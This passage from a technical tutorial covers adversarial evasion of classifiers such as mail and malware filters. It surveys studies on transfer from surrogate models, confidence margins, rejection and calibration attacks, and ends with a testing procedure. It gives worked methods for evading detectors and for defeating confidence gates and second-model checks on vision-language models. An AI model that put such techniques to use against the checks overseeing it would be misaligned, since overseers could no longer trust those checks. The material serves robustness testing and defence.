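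| 0.05 | −2.944 | 2.148 | 24% |

Catching the file at −0.1 raises the operator's false alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, but catching it at −2.944 would block almost a quarter of all benign files. From the top row to the bottom row, the attacker's change grows by 84%, while the false alarms grow about sixtyfold.

The argument is weaker against an operator who has already set the threshold at a false-positive limit, as operators of malware detectors usually do, because lowering it would push false positives over the limit. An attack that only just gets under the threshold may be fairly safe there. But thresholds also move for reasons unrelated to any attack, such as retraining or a new sample of benign files, and different operators can run the same detector at different settings. *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a study of malicious software packages, considers one deployment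 on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and another inside a company with a rate of 10%. The company's detector could easily catch a package that barely evades the one on PyPI.

Some systems also have a second, lower threshold. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) describe a layered detector. A lightweight model clears files that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a sandbox, where the system runs them and monitors their behavior. A file whose score has been pushed just below 0.5 could still fall between the two thresholds and go to the sandbox. Ponte and colleagues point out that attackers may aim for scores below the lower threshold, which then acts as their confidence target.

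### The digit and PDF experiments

Biggio and colleagues tested the score-minimizing attacker on two tasks. In one, it attacked the linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, which they had trained on 100 images of 784 pixels each. The attacker could change a "3" by a total of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. It used the full 5,000, in 500 steps of 10 grey levels each.

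The attack minimizes

g(x) − (λ/n) × Σ k((x − x_i)/h), summed over n known benign examples x_i.

The function k is 1 when x coincides with a benign example and falls towards 0 with distance. The bandwidth h sets how fast it falls, and λ sets how much weight resemblance gets relative to a low score. The mixture of 3 and 7 described earlier came from λ = 10. The resemblance term was unnecessary here, since the classifier reliably labelled the altered "3" as a "7" even with λ = 0.

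The other task was closer to the mail filter. Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 benign ones from the web, and randomly split them into training and test halves five times. The features were counts of about 100 keywords in the file's structure. Under the add-only rule for PDFs, the attacker could raise the counts by up to 50 in total. They then measured the share of malicious files missed at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

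Linear SVMs missed almost every file after 5 to 10 additions. The attack raised the most useful keyword count to its cap of 100, then moved on to the next, as the L1 formula predicts for a linear score. The keyword was usually /Linearized, which marks a file arranged for fast viewing online. SVMs with a curved (RBF) kernel took more additions to evade.

Neural networks misleadingly seemed much more robust than either, because the attack stopped after a few steps on most files, where the network's output was almost flat. Adding the resemblance term (λ = 500) gave the attack a direction to follow again, and it evaded the networks far more often. The attack had been following the output after the sigmoid. Using the sum before the sigmoid might also have helped, though saturated units inside the network could have caused some of the flatness. On linear SVMs, the resemblance term made the attack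 less successful because it led to less direct paths.

In a second version of the experiment, a gray-box attacker trained a surrogate on only 100 files labeled by the target, then attacked the surrogate. Success fell only slightly. Training on the true labels instead gave similar results, so the attacker may not need to query the target.

These results showed that an attacker can evade curved classifiers with or without the weights, but they are imprecise. Each half of the data held about 250 benign files, so a false-positive rate of 0.5% is about one file, and one unusual file could shift the threshold a long way. The experiment also counted misses at only one false-positive rate and did not compare the low-scoring files with files changed only enough to flip the classification. It therefore supports the attack method more directly than the claim that extra confidence helps an attack survive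 a moved threshold.

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, describes later work in which attackers with full knowledge completely evaded the target by inserting the chosen features into real malicious PDFs after the end-of-file marker.

### Evasion at a fixed false-positive rate in recent studies

Some malware detectors in more recent studies are still easy to evade at a fixed false-positive rate, but the attacker's success depends heavily on what they may change. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a Windows detector that is updated as malware changes, using five monthly updates and three false-positive rates. An attacker who knew the detector's weights and edited the features directly, within an L∞ budget, succeeded every time. MalGuise, which rewrites the program itself while keeping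 it working, succeeded 13% of the time with access only to the detector's scores.

The 100% figure overstates the threat from a real malware author, because there may be no working program with the edited features. The 13% figure may understate it, since a better search could succeed more often. Extra training on attacked examples reduced the two rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%, but training against one attack gave no protection against the other. A tester who ran only the attack a detector was trained against would have wrongly concluded that the detector was protected against both.

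MalGuise is also a modern example of a bare flip, since its search ends as soon as the detector's confidence drops below the threshold. When Li and colleagues needed attacked files for training, they had to run MalGuise separately at all three false-positive rates, because whether a file evades the detector depends on the threshold. Continuing the search beyond that point would make the files more likely to evade detection if an operator later lowered the threshold, but would take more queries and edits.

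Attackers can also greatly reduce detection without minimizing any score. In *One Detector Fits All*, the best detector caught 95.3% of malicious packages at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 24.3% after obfuscation, which disguises a program's code. A success rate at one threshold doesn't show how far below it the successful files scored, so testers also need the scores to know how those files would fare against a stricter threshold.

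### A bound for an unseen classifier

Let ĝ be the surrogate's score and g the target's, and suppose that they differ by at most δ on the altered file. Then

g(x) ≤ ĝ(x) + δ.

If ĝ(x) is below −δ, then g(x) is below 0 and the file passes. At exactly −δ, the target's score could be 0, which the filter flags. To guarantee confidence c in "benign" on the target, the attacker needs a surrogate score of −logit(c) − δ or lower. With δ = 1, guaranteeing 95% confidence requires a surrogate score of −3.944 or lower, instead of −2.944.

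The same bound applies to a lowered threshold, because lowering the threshold by δ has the same effect on decisions as adding δ to every score. The attacker can therefore treat the old filter as a surrogate for the new one.

The bound is sufficient but not necessary, because a file can pass with less margin if the two scores happen to agree. The bound also depends on the scale of the scores, so a tester should measure δ after rescaling the target's score to match the surrogate's as closely as possible. The relevant difference is the one on the altered file, where two classifiers that agree on ordinary files may disagree badly.

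To see how, suppose the attacker's surrogate for the mail filter has weights (2, 1, 2) and bias −2. It has learned the wrong sign for φ₂, the resemblance to an office document. On the example file it scores 3.5, exactly like the target, so δ looks like zero. The attacker now follows the surrogate's weights:

| L2 change | Surrogate's score | Target's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
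| 1.167 | 0 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.148 | −2.944 | −1.512 | 1.432 |

(The last row ignores the limits on the features.) An example that barely flips the surrogate's decision fails on the target. One that the surrogate labels "benign" with 95% confidence succeeds by a clear margin, although the target is only 82% confident. The difference between the two models' scores grows as the attack pushes further, but more slowly than the surrogate's score falls, so extra confidence on the surrogate still helps against the target.

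Whether this happens depends on the angle θ between the two sets of weights. Per unit of L2 distance, the target's score falls by ‖w‖₂ × cos θ. Here cos θ is 7/9, so flipping the target takes an L2 distance of 1.167 / (7/9) = 1.5. If the cosine were zero, no amount of confidence on the surrogate would help, and if it were negative, each further step would raise the target's score. For instance, a surrogate that used only φ₂, with a positive weight, would lead the attacker to make the file look less like an office document, which would raise the target's score.

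In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derive the same cosine for nonlinear classifiers, using the gradients of the attacker's loss in place of the weights. They also find that a target with larger gradients is easier to attack from any surrogate, and that a surrogate is less useful if its loss changes a lot when its training data change. An attack on such a surrogate may settle in a dip in the loss that the target doesn't share, where high confidence is little evidence that the attack will work on the target.

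Demontis and colleagues tested this on several tasks, including a binary one, telling handwritten 8s from 9s. The target and the surrogate had separate training sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker made no queries. On average, simpler, more strongly regularized surrogates produced examples that transferred better, even with only 20% of the surrogate training data. These examples also needed larger changes to succeed. The researchers used maximum-confidence attacks throughout because, they say, these are widely acknowledged to transfer better, so the experiments compare surrogates rather than levels of confidence.

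The resemblance term offers another way to deal with δ. Biggio and colleagues reasoned that a surrogate's score is more reliable near known benign files, so an attack that stays close to them should face a smaller difference. In the PDF experiments with SVMs, however, the term brought no significant improvement when the attacker used a surrogate. It did help against the RBF SVM when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

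### How transfer changes with κ

Carlini and Wagner trained two handwritten-digit classifiers, each on half of the training data. They attacked the first with the confidence parameter κ set to values from 0 to 40, then tested the resulting adversarial examples on the second. The share that also fooled the second classifier rose linearly until κ = 20, where it levelled off near 100%.

We would expect this pattern from the bound if the necessary margin varied fairly evenly between 0 and 20 across images. The pattern doesn't verify the bound, because nobody measured δ, and the altered image itself changes as κ rises. But it does show that reported confidence is too coarse a measure for transfer. At κ = 10, the first network's confidence is at least 99.96%, yet the transfer rate was only halfway through its rise. At κ = 20, the probability rounds to 1 in single precision. An attacker who stopped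 at 99.9% confidence would have missed most of the benefit.

Against a defensively distilled network, the transfer rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. The distilled network's much larger outputs can't explain this, because their scale doesn't affect its decisions. Whatever the cause, a margin that works against one target can be too small for another.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, tried a harder target. The Madry model is the digit classifier that MarginAttack faced in the public challenge, which limited changes to the same L∞ budget of 0.3 as the model's training. Sharma and Chen dropped the limit. They made examples on ordinary networks of the same design, either one network or an ensemble of three, and tested them on the Madry model. In a targeted attack the model had to give a particular wrong digit, while in an untargeted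 one any wrong digit counted. The Carlini-Wagner attack gave these success rates on 1,000 images:

| κ | One surrogate, targeted | Three surrogates, targeted | Three surrogates, untargeted | Mean L2 change, three surrogates, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.48 |
| 30 | 4.8% | 69.4% | 71.3% | 4.86 |
| 50 | 51.5% | 92.9% | 99.1% | 8.04 |
| 70 | 75.8% | 34.8% | 99.0% | 10.88 |

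(The mean changes cover successful examples only.)

Up to κ = 50, more confidence helped in every column. The surrogate also mattered. At κ = 30, the ensemble's targeted success rate was 14 times that of the single network. Larger changes don't fully explain this, because the ensemble succeeded 69.4% of the time with a mean change of 4.86, while the single network at κ = 50 succeeded 51.5% of the time with a mean change of 5.46. An example that fools three networks presumably depends less on the peculiarities of any one of them.

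Targeted success also depended on how the attack distributed its changes across pixels. Sharma and Chen tested a version with an added L1 penalty, which favours changing fewer pixels by larger amounts. At κ = 10 with three surrogates, the penalty raised targeted success from 1.1% to 27.4%. At κ = 50, this version reached 98.5% with a slightly smaller mean L2 change than the standard attack.

These successes required large changes to the images. At κ = 50, the targeted examples from the ensemble had a mean L∞ change of 0.987, more than three times the limit the Madry model was trained to resist, so the results don't show that the defence fails within that limit. An L2 change of 8.04 is as large as turning about 65 of the 784 pixels from black to white, so a tester should also check that the digit is still recognizable. Sharma and Chen argue from sample images that the L1 version causes little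 visual distortion.

Neither experiment shows whether high-κ examples transfer better because the surrogate is more confident in them or because their perturbations are larger, since raising κ increases both. One way to separate the two effects would be to scale up a perturbation that barely flips the surrogate's decision until it is as large as the high-κ perturbation, then compare their transfer rates.

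### Where more confidence does not help

The clearest exception in the table above is the drop between κ = 50 and κ = 70. Targeted success from the ensemble fell from 92.9% to 34.8%, and from 98.5% to 67.2% for the version with the L1 penalty. Sharma and Chen don't explain the drop, and their success rate doesn't distinguish examples that failed to transfer from searches that never reached the required margin on the surrogates.

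The second explanation seems more likely. By κ = 70 the most altered pixel had already moved across nearly its whole range, which left the search less room, and a margin of 70 is probably harder to reach on three networks together than on one. With a single surrogate, the targeted rate was still rising at κ = 70. If this is right, the attacker set a higher confidence target than the search could reach on the surrogates, as in Balli and colleagues' CT-imaging test, and the remedy is to keep the best example found at any κ. A binary filter has only one wrong class, so neither the targeted nor the untargeted figures apply to it exactly.

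A theoretical result from September 2026 shows why a larger margin is no guarantee. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), transfer to an unseen model is certain when D < γ²/2, where γ is the ideal margin of the attacker's chosen class and D measures the model's divergence. If D averages at most D̄ over the possible targets, the share of targets that the example fools is at least

1 − 2D̄/γ², or zero if that is negative.

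With D̄ = 0.02, a margin of 0.2 guarantees nothing, while a margin of 0.5 guarantees 84%. This resembles the δ bound, but it limits the average difference instead of the largest one. If D̄ stays fixed, the guarantee never falls as γ grows. In the surrogate example above, however, the difference grew as the attack went further. An attack that increases D̄ faster than γ² loses its guarantee.

An attack that has a very strong effect on the surrogate can have almost none on other models. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tests attacks on large models that answer questions about images. The attacker alters an image so that the model's confidence no longer separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This separation is measured by the AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. The attacks cut the AUROC by 0.444 to 0.760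 on the model they were made for, but the same images cut it by at most 0.051 in 18 comparisons on other models. The experiment did not vary κ, and its goal was not simply to flip a decision, so it doesn't rule out that more confidence would have helped.

Choosing a better surrogate in advance is also difficult. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by robustness and used one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. Robustness didn't predict transfer, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 across attacks, though ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici that found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example will transfer to an unseen model.

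An attacker without access to the target therefore can't calculate the δ that the bound requires. A tester who has both classifiers can measure it by recording the two scores for every altered file and plotting the difference against the surrogate's margin. If the difference grows more slowly than the margin, a higher confidence target should improve transfer. If it grows as fast as the margin, the attacker needs a different surrogate.

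## Rejecting low-confidence inputs and testing that defence

With rejection, the filter decides automatically only if one class reaches a required confidence, and sends everything else to a person or a slower system for review. If the required confidence is 0.9, the mail filter blocks files that score 2.197 or more, delivers files that score −2.197 or less, and sends the rest to review.

The filter blocks the example file, which scores 3.5. Its attacker now has two boundaries to think about besides the old one at 0:

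| Goal | Score to reach | L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Send the file to review | just below 2.197 | 0.434 |
| Make "benign" the likelier class | just below 0 | 1.167 |
| Get the file delivered without review | −2.197 | 1.899 |

(If script and scrambled content can't go below zero, the last figure rises to 1.932.)

To get a wrong automatic decision, the attacker must therefore move the score 63% further than for a flip, while getting the file into review takes only 37% as much movement as a flip. For an attacker who wants delivery, the rule has the same effect as lowering the threshold to −2.197, but it treats doubtful files differently. With the invented benign scores used earlier (a bell curve with mean −4 and standard deviation 1.5), the lower threshold would block 11.5% of benign files. Rejection sends almost all of those files to review instead, and automatically blocks only about 0.002%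 of benign files. At 100,000 benign files a day, this creates about 11,500 reviews a day even without any attacks.

Someone who wants to swamp the reviewers can add to that number by making small changes to files, even benign ones. An average benign file, at −4, needs an L2 change of only 0.601 to land in the review band. An operator with a growing backlog may have to lower the required confidence, which makes the change needed for delivery smaller again. At 0.8, the example file needs a change of 1.629.

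### Choosing the required confidence

If the filter's confidence c is calibrated, the expected cost of accepting its decision is (1 − c) times the cost of a mistake. Review is worthwhile when it costs less than that, so a required confidence of 0.9 suits an operator whose reviews each cost a tenth as much as a mistake.

The band is lopsided when misses and false alarms are not equally bad. Suppose a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a review is a tenth as bad as a false alarm. The filter should then deliver a file only if its probability of being malicious is at most 0.1/4 = 0.025, a score of −3.664, but should still block files that score 2.197 or more. The attacker must now make a change of size 2.388 to get the example file delivered. This assumes that reviewers are always right and that every review is equally burdensome, which a flood of files could make untrue.

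How strict a required confidence of 0.9 is depends on the scale of the scores, as with any confidence target. If the filter's scores were half as large, the example file would go to review even without an attack.

### An ensemble of specialists

Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples Through an Ensemble of Specialists*, built an image classifier meant to give low confidence on adversarial images. They had found that attacks on images of one class mostly lead to a few wrong classes. For each class, they trained one specialist network on the wrong classes that accounted for at least 80% of these errors, and another on all the remaining classes. They also trained a generalist on every class. With ten classes, this makes 21 networks, and each class appears in the training sets of 11 of them.

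If all 11 vote for their class, the ensemble reports their average confidence. Otherwise it reports the average of all 21 networks, which keeps the confidence low. If one of the 11 doesn't vote for the class, that network gives it a probability of at most 0.5. The other ten give it at most 1 each, and the ten networks that weren't trained on the class should give it roughly 0, so the average is at most about 10.5/21, or 0.5. Both adversarial and ordinary images therefore need all 11 votes to get a higher confidence than that.

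Abbasi and Gagné tested the ensemble on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with three attacks, including DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. The ensemble's confidence was below 0.5 on most of the altered images it misclassified. Rejecting images below that threshold left far fewer errors than the same rule did with a single network or an ordinary ensemble of five. However, the ensemble was also less confident on some unaltered images, mainly in CIFAR-10.

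These attacks didn't aim for high confidence, and Abbasi and Gagné made all the altered images on a separate network. The results therefore show some protection against transferred attacks, but they don't measure how well the defence would hold against an attacker who targeted all 21 networks at once and aimed for high confidence.

The design also isn't useful for binary classifiers. With only two classes, an attack can only move an input from one class to the other, so each specialist would have a single class to learn.

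### Using the confidence of an adversarially trained network

Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, tested rejection against an attacker who wanted high confidence. They started with adversarial training, in which developers make the most harmful change to each training image that a set limit allows, then train the network to classify the altered image correctly. They argued that a network trained this way may still make many low-confidence mistakes under attack but should make few high-confidence ones.

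The argument is short. Let R be the network's average cross-entropy loss when every input has undergone the worst allowed change. If an attacker can give a wrong class a probability of p, the correct class has at most 1 − p, and the loss on that input is at least −ln(1 − p). Only a limited share of inputs can have such a large loss without raising the average above R. That share is at most

R / (−ln(1 − p)).

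With R = 0.5, the bound is 72% for p = 0.5, 22% for p = 0.9 and 11% for p = 0.99. The bound falls as the required confidence rises, but slowly. It also depends on the true worst case, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network.

For the test, Wu and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had trained against L∞ changes of about 0.03, on pixels that run from 0 to 1. They chose 1,000 images that it classified correctly. For each image they ran a gradient attack towards all nine wrong classes, with ten random starts, and kept the result with the highest confidence. This table gives the share of images for which the attack produced a wrong answer that the network would accept:

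| L∞ budget | No rejection | Required confidence 0.9 | Required confidence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% |

At small budgets, rejection removed most of the wrong answers. At 0.030, about the budget the network had trained against, a required confidence of 0.9 removed only one in seven wrong answers. Raising it to 0.99 removed about half, but also rejected nearly a quarter of the unaltered images the network had classified correctly. On a network without adversarial training, rejection barely helped. Even at the smallest budget and a required confidence of 0.99, the attack succeeded on 98.9% of images, compared with 99.3% without rejection.

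The results depended heavily on the strength of the attack. In an earlier experiment on the same network, Wu and colleagues used a modified Carlini-Wagner attack at a budget of 0.030 and reached 90% confidence in a wrong class on 26 of 300 images, or 8.7%. From this they estimated, with 90% statistical confidence, that such examples existed for at most 18.7% of images. They then found them for 29.7% of images with their own gradient attack. Their estimate had accounted for the small sample but not for examples that the first attack missed.

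Wu and colleagues also tried to correct doubtful images instead of rejecting them, by searching the neighbourhood of each image for the point where the network was most confident. At a budget of 0.010, this restored the right answer for 94 of 352 successful attacks and made the answer wrong for 27 of 8,648 unsuccessful ones. The search would never change the mail filter's answer, because with a linear score the most confident point within a given distance is always on the same side of the boundary as the input.

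They suspected that 0.03 was too large a region in which to require confident, correct answers. They suggested it would be better to require them only close to each image and to train for low confidence further out.

### Training a network to be unsure

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, developed a method along these lines. Half of each training batch consists of ordinary images with their ordinary labels. For the other half, an attack looks for the allowed change that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class, and the network learns to be less sure of the result. Its target is a mixture:

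target = λ × (all probability on the correct class) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability for every class),

where λ = (1 − size of the change/ε)^ρ.

Both the size and ε are in L∞, and Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes λ fall very quickly. For a binary classifier, the target probability of the correct class is (1 + λ)/2:

| Size of change, as a share of ε | λ | Target probability of correct class | Equivalent score |
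|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | unlimited |
| 1% | 0.904 | 0.952 | 2.99 |
| 5% | 0.599 | 0.799 | 1.38 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.674 | 0.73 |
| 25% | 0.056 | 0.528 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to predict the correct class with full confidence on every training example. The network can't sensibly extend that prediction to changes beyond the budget, because they may produce an input that belongs to another class. Stutz and colleagues reasoned that a network can safely extend low confidence to larger changes and other norms.

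The same target makes it easy for an attacker to send an input to review. At a required confidence of 0.9, a binary classifier that matched the target exactly would send an attacked input to review after a change of only 2.2% of ε. The training deliberately accepts this weakness to make it harder for an attacker to get a wrong answer accepted. This may suit an operator who has reviewers to spare or can drop doubtful inputs.

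To compare networks, Stutz and colleagues set each one's required confidence so that it still accepted 99% of the unaltered images it classified correctly. They then computed a confidence-thresholded error, which divides the first of these counts by the second:

- the number of test images for which some allowed change produces a wrong answer that the network accepts
- the number of test images for which some allowed change, including no change at all, produces any answer that the network accepts

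If the network can accept some version of 950 out of 1,000 images, and an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted for 380 of those 950, the error is 40%. The 380 excludes images that the attacker can only send to review, so a network could have an error of zero and still let an attacker send every image to review. The operator has to measure separately how many images an attacker can send there.

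They ran seven kinds of attack, most of which directly maximized confidence in a wrong class, and counted an image as an error if any of them succeeded. The table compares ordinary adversarial training (first figure) with their method (second figure). Both networks trained only on L∞ changes and both could reject:

| Attack | Handwritten digits | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
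| L∞, budget used in training | 1.7% / 7.4% | 56.0% / 39.1% | 62.7% / 68.4% |
| L∞, larger budget | 100% / 11.9% | 88.4% / 53.1% | 93.7% / 92.4% |
| L2 | 81.5% / 0.3% | 99.4% / 29.0% | 98.4% / 52.2% |
| L1 | 24.6% / 1.8% | 99.5% / 31.7% | 98.4% / 58.8% |

The method helped most against attacks that neither network had trained on, as Stutz and colleagues had hoped. Its error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images after rejection was also lower, at 6.7% compared with 15.5% for ordinary adversarial training. But at the training budget, an attacker who aimed for high confidence still got a wrong answer accepted on about two thirds of CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than with ordinary adversarial training. At the larger budget, the attacker succeeded on nine in ten. Rejecting up to 5% of the correctly classified unaltered images, instead of 1%, improved the results only slightly.

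Even these figures may be too low. On the house numbers, the best single run of any attack produced an error of 23.6% against the new method, but the combined runs reached 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the gap as evidence that their network is harder to attack. It also makes their measurement less certain, because if different runs expose different weaknesses, more runs might expose others.

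An attack on a network trained in this way can easily stall, because the network's output barely changes around its training images. Stutz and colleagues therefore undid every step that failed to increase confidence and then reduced the step size. They also started one run from the unaltered image, and they needed up to 1,000 steps, where 200 were enough against ordinary adversarial training. The choice of what to maximize also matters when there are many classes, because lowering confidence in the right class can leave the rest spread evenly over the others, and the network then rejects the input. This problem disappears with two classes, because any confidence taken from "malicious" goes to "benign".

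### Rejecting scores that are too high

An operator can also take the opposite precaution and treat a file as suspicious if it looks too benign. An attacker who pushes the score as far as possible may end up well outside the range of genuine inputs. This happened with the altered arctic fox photographs, whose raw outputs for "radio" were far above those of any genuine image. The operator has to check the raw score, because the reported probability may round to 1 long before the score becomes that extreme.

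Suppose the mail filter's operator also sends to review any file that scores lower than 99.9% of benign files. With the same invented bell curve, the cutoff is −8.635. An attacker who uses all of an L2 budget of 5 would lower the example file's score to −11.5 and trigger the check.

An attacker can pass the second check by stopping earlier. Setting κ to 4 in the Carlini-Wagner loss gives a file that scores about −4, the same as an average benign file. This takes an L2 change of 2.5, compared with 1.899 for delivery without the second check. The operator can't prevent this by tightening the cutoff. Most benign files have to pass, so the filter must accept some range of scores, and an attacker who knows the filter can aim for the middle of that range.

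The check does limit an attacker who has only a surrogate. The accepted range runs from −8.635 to −2.197, so an attacker who aims for its centre can tolerate a difference of up to 3.2 between the surrogate's score and the target's. Without the check, the attacker could tolerate a larger difference by pushing the score further.

More elaborate detectors look for unusual patterns in a network's internal activations. Stutz and colleagues tested two of these on the house numbers. One uses Mahalanobis distance to compare activations with those typical of each class, and the other estimates how the activations of neighbouring images spread out. At the training budget, the first had an error of 73.0% and the second 91.0%. A tester should therefore attack the classifier and the detector together, with a loss that penalizes both a failed attack and an unusual score.

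### Changing the confidence and leaving the label alone

Once an operator acts on confidence, an attacker may have no need to change the label. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, describe four attacks of this kind. All of them keep the predicted class the same and change only how sure the classifier is:

- An underconfidence attack lowers confidence on every input.
- An overconfidence attack raises it on every input.
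- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers it where the classifier is right and raises it where the classifier is wrong.
- A random confidence attack picks a random target for each input and moves the confidence there.

For the mail filter, the first is the flood of reviews. The second matters for malicious files that the filter already scores as more likely benign than malicious. A malicious file that scores −1 goes to review, but an L2 change of 0.399 lowers its score to −2.197, and the filter delivers it. The third requires the correct labels, which an attacker can have because the author of a malicious file knows that it is malicious.

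Obadinma and colleagues ran most of their attacks with access only to the classifier's reported probabilities. These are the results for a ResNet-50, a common image network, on CIFAR-100:

| Attack | Average confidence | Expected calibration error | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 43 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 1 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 42 |
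| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 43 |

The network was right 88.1% of the time in every row, so a test that counted only changed decisions would have missed all four attacks. On traffic signs, where a similar network was right 97.2% of the time, the underconfidence attack cut average confidence from 0.980 to 0.591. A system that required a confidence of 0.9 would presumably have sent most of these correct answers to review.

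Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. Starting from about 90% confidence, lowering it by ten points took an average of 8.5 queries on the CIFAR-100 network, while raising it by about as much took 36.5. On a Vision Transformer, the averages were 20 and 884. The logit scale explains part of the difference. In a binary classifier, going from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the logit by 0.811, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 changes it by 2.398. These networks have 100 classes, so the comparison is only approximate, and it can't account for the 44-fold difference on the Vision Transformer.

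Calibration error is a poor guide to whether rejection still works. The Vision Transformer was right 93.5% of the time on CIFAR-100, with an average confidence of 0.882. The overconfidence attack raised its confidence to 0.974 and lowered its calibration error from 0.064 to 0.043. This made the classifier look better calibrated, even though wrong answers with higher confidence are more likely to get past a reviewer.

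The defences have the same problem. Obadinma and colleagues' most successful one, compression scaling, maps low confidence values into a higher and narrower range, on the assumption that an accurate classifier is seldom wrong. Under the maximum miscalibration attack, it reduced the CIFAR-100 network's calibration error to 0.218, compared with 0.643 for temperature scaling. But if the mapping keeps inputs in the same order of confidence, it can't help an operator separate right answers from wrong ones. In the extreme case, a classifier that is right 88% of the time could report 0.88 for every input, which would give it zero calibration error but leave the operator no basis for choosing which inputs to reject.

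Adversarial training gave a calibration error of 0.431 after the same attack and lowered accuracy to 79.0%. Training on the calibration attacks themselves gave a higher error, 0.504. Detecting the attacks is also hard. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector separated conventional attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but its AUROC was only 0.781 on overconfidence attacks. The AUROC of a detector that looks for unusual frequency patterns fell from 1.00 to 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

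### Confidence gates on larger models

Operators now use similar rules, often called confidence gates, for systems that answer questions. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, from August 2026, tests these gates on four models that answer questions about images. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 and had to keep the model's answer identical, character for character. The researchers attacked seven confidence measures on three sets of questions, giving 84 combinations across the four models.

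When the attacker knew which answers were correct, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 cases, meaning that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. The reversal was nearly complete in most cases. Each of the seven measures had a median AUROC between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack and at most 0.09 after it. An attacker without that knowledge can lower high confidence and raise low confidence, since confident answers are more often right. This weaker attack reduced the AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two measures it was tested on.

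They then simulated a gate, with its threshold set on unaltered images to accept 10% of wrong answers. In the worst case, the attack made the gate accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model and question set, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. When the attack targeted the gate directly, accepted answers were less accurate than the model's answers as a whole in all 12 combinations of model and question set, so the operator would have done better without the gate.

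Training a more robust confidence measure on the models' internal activations helped little. For one model, the version with the lightest robustness penalty had an AUROC of 0.865 on unaltered images and 0.061 under attack. The most robust version reached 0.385 under attack, still worse than chance, and fell to 0.629 on unaltered images. The researchers did not retrain the models, so this result doesn't rule out a method like Stutz and colleagues'.

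These attacks need the model's gradients and a separate search for every image. Saving an image as a low-quality JPEG removed between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which the attacker could move the confidence. Not every attack needs gradients, however. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models that choose from a fixed list of answers, using only the answers and probabilities the models returned, and found that a confidence threshold did not reliably screen out the attack.

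An operator can also ask a second, independently trained model to check each answer. In the vision-language study, this helped only as long as the attacker couldn't work on the second model:

| Attacker's access to the second model | Average AUROC of its check |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None | 0.571 |
| Yes-or-no verdicts | 0.601 |
| Scores | 0.480 |
| Gradients | 0.287 |

The researchers treat the two middle values, 0.571 and 0.601, as too close to rank. An attacker who could see the second model's scores brought its check below chance, so an operator who relies on a second model has reason to keep its scores private. An attacker who saw only the verdicts could reverse about half of the second model's decisions. For the strongest pair of models, the decisions that survived had started an average of 0.335 from the second model's threshold, compared with 0.047 for those that changed.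 The distance from the threshold before an attack therefore gives the operator some indication of which checks are likely to hold.

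## Measuring and reporting robustness at a stated confidence

A claim such as "attackers evaded the filter 40% of the time" means little without the budget, the norm and the confidence that the attacker had to reach. A tester can report all of these in one graph of success against budget, with a separate curve for each confidence target. The procedure is:

1. Fix the filter as it will run in practice, including the decision threshold, any rejection rule and any temperature or base-rate correction.
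2. Take malicious files that played no part in training or in setting the threshold, and record each file's raw score. Count separately the files that the filter already misses.
3. Choose the norm, the range of budgets and the parts of the file that the attacker may edit.
4. For each confidence target, run several attacks on every file and keep the smallest change that reaches the target. Check each altered file's final score, and check that the file still does its damage.
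5. For each target, plot the share of files whose smallest successful change is within the budget.

The budgets and the editable parts depend on who the attacker is. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and derive the attack from those three. Capability includes how many files the attacker controls, which features they can change and by how much. Ordinary cross-validation can't replace this exercise, because it assumes future inputs will resemble the ones already collected.

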